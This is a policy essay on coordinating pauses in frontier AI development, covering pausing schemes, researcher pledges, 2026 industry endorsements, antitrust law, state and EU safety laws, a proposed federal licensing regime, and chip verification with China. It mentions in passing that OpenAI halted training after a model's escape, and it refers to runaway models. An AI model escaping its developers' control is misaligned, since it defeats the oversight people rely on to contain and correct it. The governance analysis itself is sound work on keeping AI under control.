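2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure, from the company, a public announcement or a third party, and take the same measures with their own similar models.
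4. Researchers contain the model, find out why it failed and work on making it safer.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

The second step would require participants to keep the weights of their frontier models private, because a company cannot restrict access to a model whose weights anyone can download.

A company that reports a danger and pauses alone falls behind, but under coordinated pausing its rivals stop too. A company that was already behind might even be quick to report a danger, because its report would also halt the leader. But every competitor would learn from the report that a dangerous ability is within reach.

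Alaga and Schuett do not specify the threshold for triggering a pause. They want it to be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but low enough not to miss a dangerous model. They also do not define which models count as similar. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% thought companies should pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but this is easy to agree on when nobody has to define "sufficiently".

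The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in who can make a company stop.

| Version | What makes companies pause | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A little of the fear of rivals, if others visibly stop | Self-judgement and free amendment |
| Agreement | A joint promise to pause under set conditions | Fear of rivals, and free amendment if the contract binds | Self-judgement, and a serious antitrust risk |
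| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every participant's models, and all pause if any model fails | Self-judgement and much of the fear of rivals | Companies that never join, or leave |
| Legal duty | A law that requires the tests and the pause | Self-judgement, free amendment and fear of domestic rivals | Foreign rivals |

All four still need a clear trigger. The third version is closer than it was in 2023, because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies have given METR access and the right to publish, but not the power to stop work at one company because of what it finds at the other.

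### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge takes effect only when enough others have signed it. Suppose Anthropic promised to stop frontier training for three months once OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had made the same promise. It would risk very little by signing first, because it would not have to pause until the last of them signed. Whether the pledge then held would depend on how much the companies feared a catastrophe. In the stag-hunt form of the two-company model, each company is willing to pause if it is sure the other will, but in the prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by cheating.

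Under one proposal, individual researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at the leading companies signed the same pledge. They could take leave, refuse any work except safety research, or walk out. A website would show how many people at each company had signed, without naming the company. The suggested list has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

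The pledge's trigger is unusually clear because it is a count of signatures, and no executive can amend the pledge. But signatories could lose their jobs, and many foreign researchers in the United States would then have about 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse consequences. The organisers would also have to confirm that signatories worked where they claimed to, without revealing the signatories' names to employers.

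A walkout by researchers also becomes less effective as models take over the research. In 2023 it would have stopped most progress at a laboratory. If Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, as the company estimates, a walkout there would stop less of the work, and near full automation it might stop very little. Researchers would therefore have to walk out before models reach the capability that the pause is meant to guard against.

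### The employees' statement and the September endorsements

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The petition, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its signatories warned that companies were close to automating AI research and that the world had no way to pace it.

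Support varied a good deal between companies. A count on July 28 found 546 signatures at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%), with percentages based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the effort, although OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future". SpaceX, which owns xAI, was absent.

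Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, called the statement decent but too soft. He welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time. But he objected that saying only that a better future "is not guaranteed" understates a danger many experts consider grave, and that "security measures" would be useless against an AI that kept improving itself. Mowshowitz partly agrees but thinks, probably correctly, that the text had to be vague because a stronger one would have attracted fewer important signatures. As a result, though, the statement fixes none of the four weaknesses by itself, and its signatories instead ask governments to build the means to fix them.

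The companies' leaders went further on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier", and that evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

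All three replies expressed public support for a slowdown, but none named a trigger, an amount or a date, so nobody could later accuse the leaders of breaking a commitment. The replies may still have helped by reducing the fear of rivals, since each leader now knew that the others would find it embarrassing to attack a slowdown. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise people would know their support was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop".

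OpenAI's training stop eight days later followed a model's escape, so it is weak evidence of whether the endorsements mattered. Anthropic's waiting period and pretraining delay are better evidence. The endorsements did not produce a joint plan or a law. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new legislation and no real enforcement eleven weeks later.

### The antitrust problem

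US antitrust law is an obstacle for companies that want to turn such support into an agreement. It prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they condemn some kinds outright, including deals to limit output. A company may decide alone to stop training, but if it agrees with its competitors that they will all stop, customers can argue that the companies have conspired to hold back better products.

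Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a case in which a society of engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws. A pause is different because the danger comes from the product itself and could kill people who never bought it, but a careful lawyer would still hesitate to approve one.

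Within days of the September endorsements, a lawsuit accused four AI companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Messages as general as "Dario is right" look like weak evidence of an agreement. But a conditional pledge is more trustworthy when it is precise and clearly depends on rivals making the same promise, and those features would also make it stronger evidence of an agreement, which increases the legal risk.

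In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation, and calls for either legislation or guidance from regulators. The two US antitrust agencies published joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024.

AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration used that phrase to describe the request. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How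 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked a panel of specialists whether companies need a formal exemption. The most common answer was that they don't, but that guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that hurt competition. Another thought the engineers' case might bar the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

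Sharing test methods or incident reports carries fairly little antitrust risk, because it does not limit what anyone sells. A joint halt to training is the hardest case. A business review letter from the Justice Department would help, but it records only the department's current intentions, and a customer could still sue. Alaga and Schuett call a shared auditor an elegant way to avoid some of the antitrust concern, since it would reduce direct contact between competitors, but the companies would still have agreed to obey the same auditor.

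The safest way to avoid antitrust liability is for a government to order the pause. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and US law generally protects competitors who lobby for one together. Clearer antitrust rules could remove an obstacle to agreements that ease each company's fear of falling behind its rivals. They would not require any company to pause, provide a way to verify that it had, or prevent it from resuming development.

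### What existing laws enforce

Three laws already apply, or soon will, to the safety frameworks in which companies make their promises.

| Law | Main duty | Freedom to rewrite the framework | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it | Yes, if the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
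| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with a new state oversight office | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models | Yes, but the duty to reduce risk remains | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it has published. If Anthropic included a pause in that framework, reached the trigger and kept developing, the state's attorney general could sue. But the company could first amend the framework to remove the pause, as long as it explained why. The law did not stop Anthropic from removing its pause commitment almost eight weeks after the law took effect.

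Companies can also choose whether to put a promise in a legal compliance document or a voluntary one. OpenAI keeps its rule on halting development in its Preparedness Framework, separate from the framework it wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company might not be legally required to keep a pause commitment that appears only in its voluntary document, although SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

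Vague wording makes commitments harder to enforce in court as well as inside the company. In February 2026, Fortune reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the model did not need those safeguards. A law that holds companies to their own written commitments gives them a reason to commit to less and to use vaguer wording.

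The penalty is also tiny relative to revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-company model, a company that breaks a mutual pause gains 30% of the market's value. A fine would have to exceed that gain to deter the company, and would have to be larger still if the company might escape detection.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed it. The legislature and governor then agreed on amendments that replaced this ban with rules close to California's.

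European law comes closest to an enforceable pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the safety chapter of a code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are within that level. They set the level themselves, but the European Commission can now question their reasoning, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine Anthropic up to 3% of its annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion at the third-quarter rate.

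The EU's power over training is less certain. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption puts tests on unreleased models outside the Act. If they are right, a company could keep training a dangerous model and using it for research in California, as long as it did not sell it in Europe. California and New York increase the penalty for breaking a promise but don't make it hard to withdraw one, while the EU partly limits companies' freedom to judge themselves and amend their promises.

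### A law that could stop training

Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would go much further. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have five parts.

| Principle | What the law would do | Weakness it mainly repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Self-judgement, by giving outsiders evidence |
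| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed third parties test models, with power to block releases and training | Self-judgement |
| Embedded evaluators | Require access close to an employee's, as in bank supervision | Self-judgement |
| Speed limit | Bar a significantly more capable model from improving its successors for 60 to 90 days | Unclear trigger, since time is easier to measure than danger |
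| Pacing the frontier | Block models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security | Fear of domestic rivals, and free amendment |

The power to block training is the largest change. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

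For the fifth principle, Amodei considered a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research but now prefers thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. An agency that enforced capability thresholds would be more impartial than a company, but it would face the same ambiguous test results, probably with fewer experts.

The waiting period avoids some of that difficulty, though an agency would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. It would also apply to every company near the American frontier, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it. Anthropic's own wait is shorter, at only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. The difference is consistent with a company wanting a longer wait but being unwilling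 to accept one alone.

Amodei would let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also says companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. These two measures would keep companies from using a weak federal law as protection against state rules and lawsuits.

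Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but firms making many small, specialised models cannot. One reply is that the rules would not cover those firms, since they are nowhere near the frontier. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and modify. But if small models are dangerous enough to regulate, the first reply fails and Sacks's complaint about cost becomes stronger.

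Some parts of the plan also favour large companies, while others favour their competitors. Licensed testing and resident evaluators are easier to manage for a company with thousands of staff, and a newcomer would have to pay for them just as it caught up. A waiting period would most hurt the company whose new models speed up its research the most, which may well be Anthropic. A firm behind the frontier could use the time to catch up, so the waiting period would be a poor way to shut out competitors.

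Congress is considering less demanding bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin with some Democratic support, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists these duties but no power to stop training. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws, whereas Amodei wants states to be free to go further. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI.

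Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances that some law will pass. The president would still have to sign it, and he said in November that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation". OpenAI's leaders also want shared limits on AI's abilities, but Parekh notes that their proposal has no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement.

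### An arrangement with China

A US law would not remove the fear of foreign rivals. Amodei accepted in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Lifland expects the 60- to 90-day wait to delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which would fit within that lead, but a pause of several years would exceed it.

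A longer pause would need an agreement with China that each side could check. Inspectors would have to know roughly how many advanced chips the other country has and where they are. Because few factories can make such chips, new ones are easier to count than smuggled ones or those already in use. Satellites can find a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but they cannot show what its computers are doing.

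Scher and colleagues would require countries to register and monitor even small clusters of chips, if they are more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of that size would take about 18 days to reach the limit above which developers need approval for a training run, and about five years to reach the absolute limit.

Inspectors would then have to check what the registered chips were used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model's weights during training. The developer would later hand over an account of the training run, and inspectors would repeat short sections of it to see whether they produced the recorded weights. This could expose a run that broke the rules without inspectors watching all of it. It would be less useful for enforcing a ban on AI-led research, where the violation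 would be running a finished model for a forbidden purpose. Both countries would also worry that inspectors might steal their training methods.

The US and China have agreed on nothing close to this. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said they had agreed that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

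A channel for reporting AI incidents could help clarify what should trigger a pause, because each government might learn from the other's accidents which abilities are dangerous. It might also keep one side from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack. But neither government has agreed to limit training or admit inspectors, so neither has any assurance that the other would stop.
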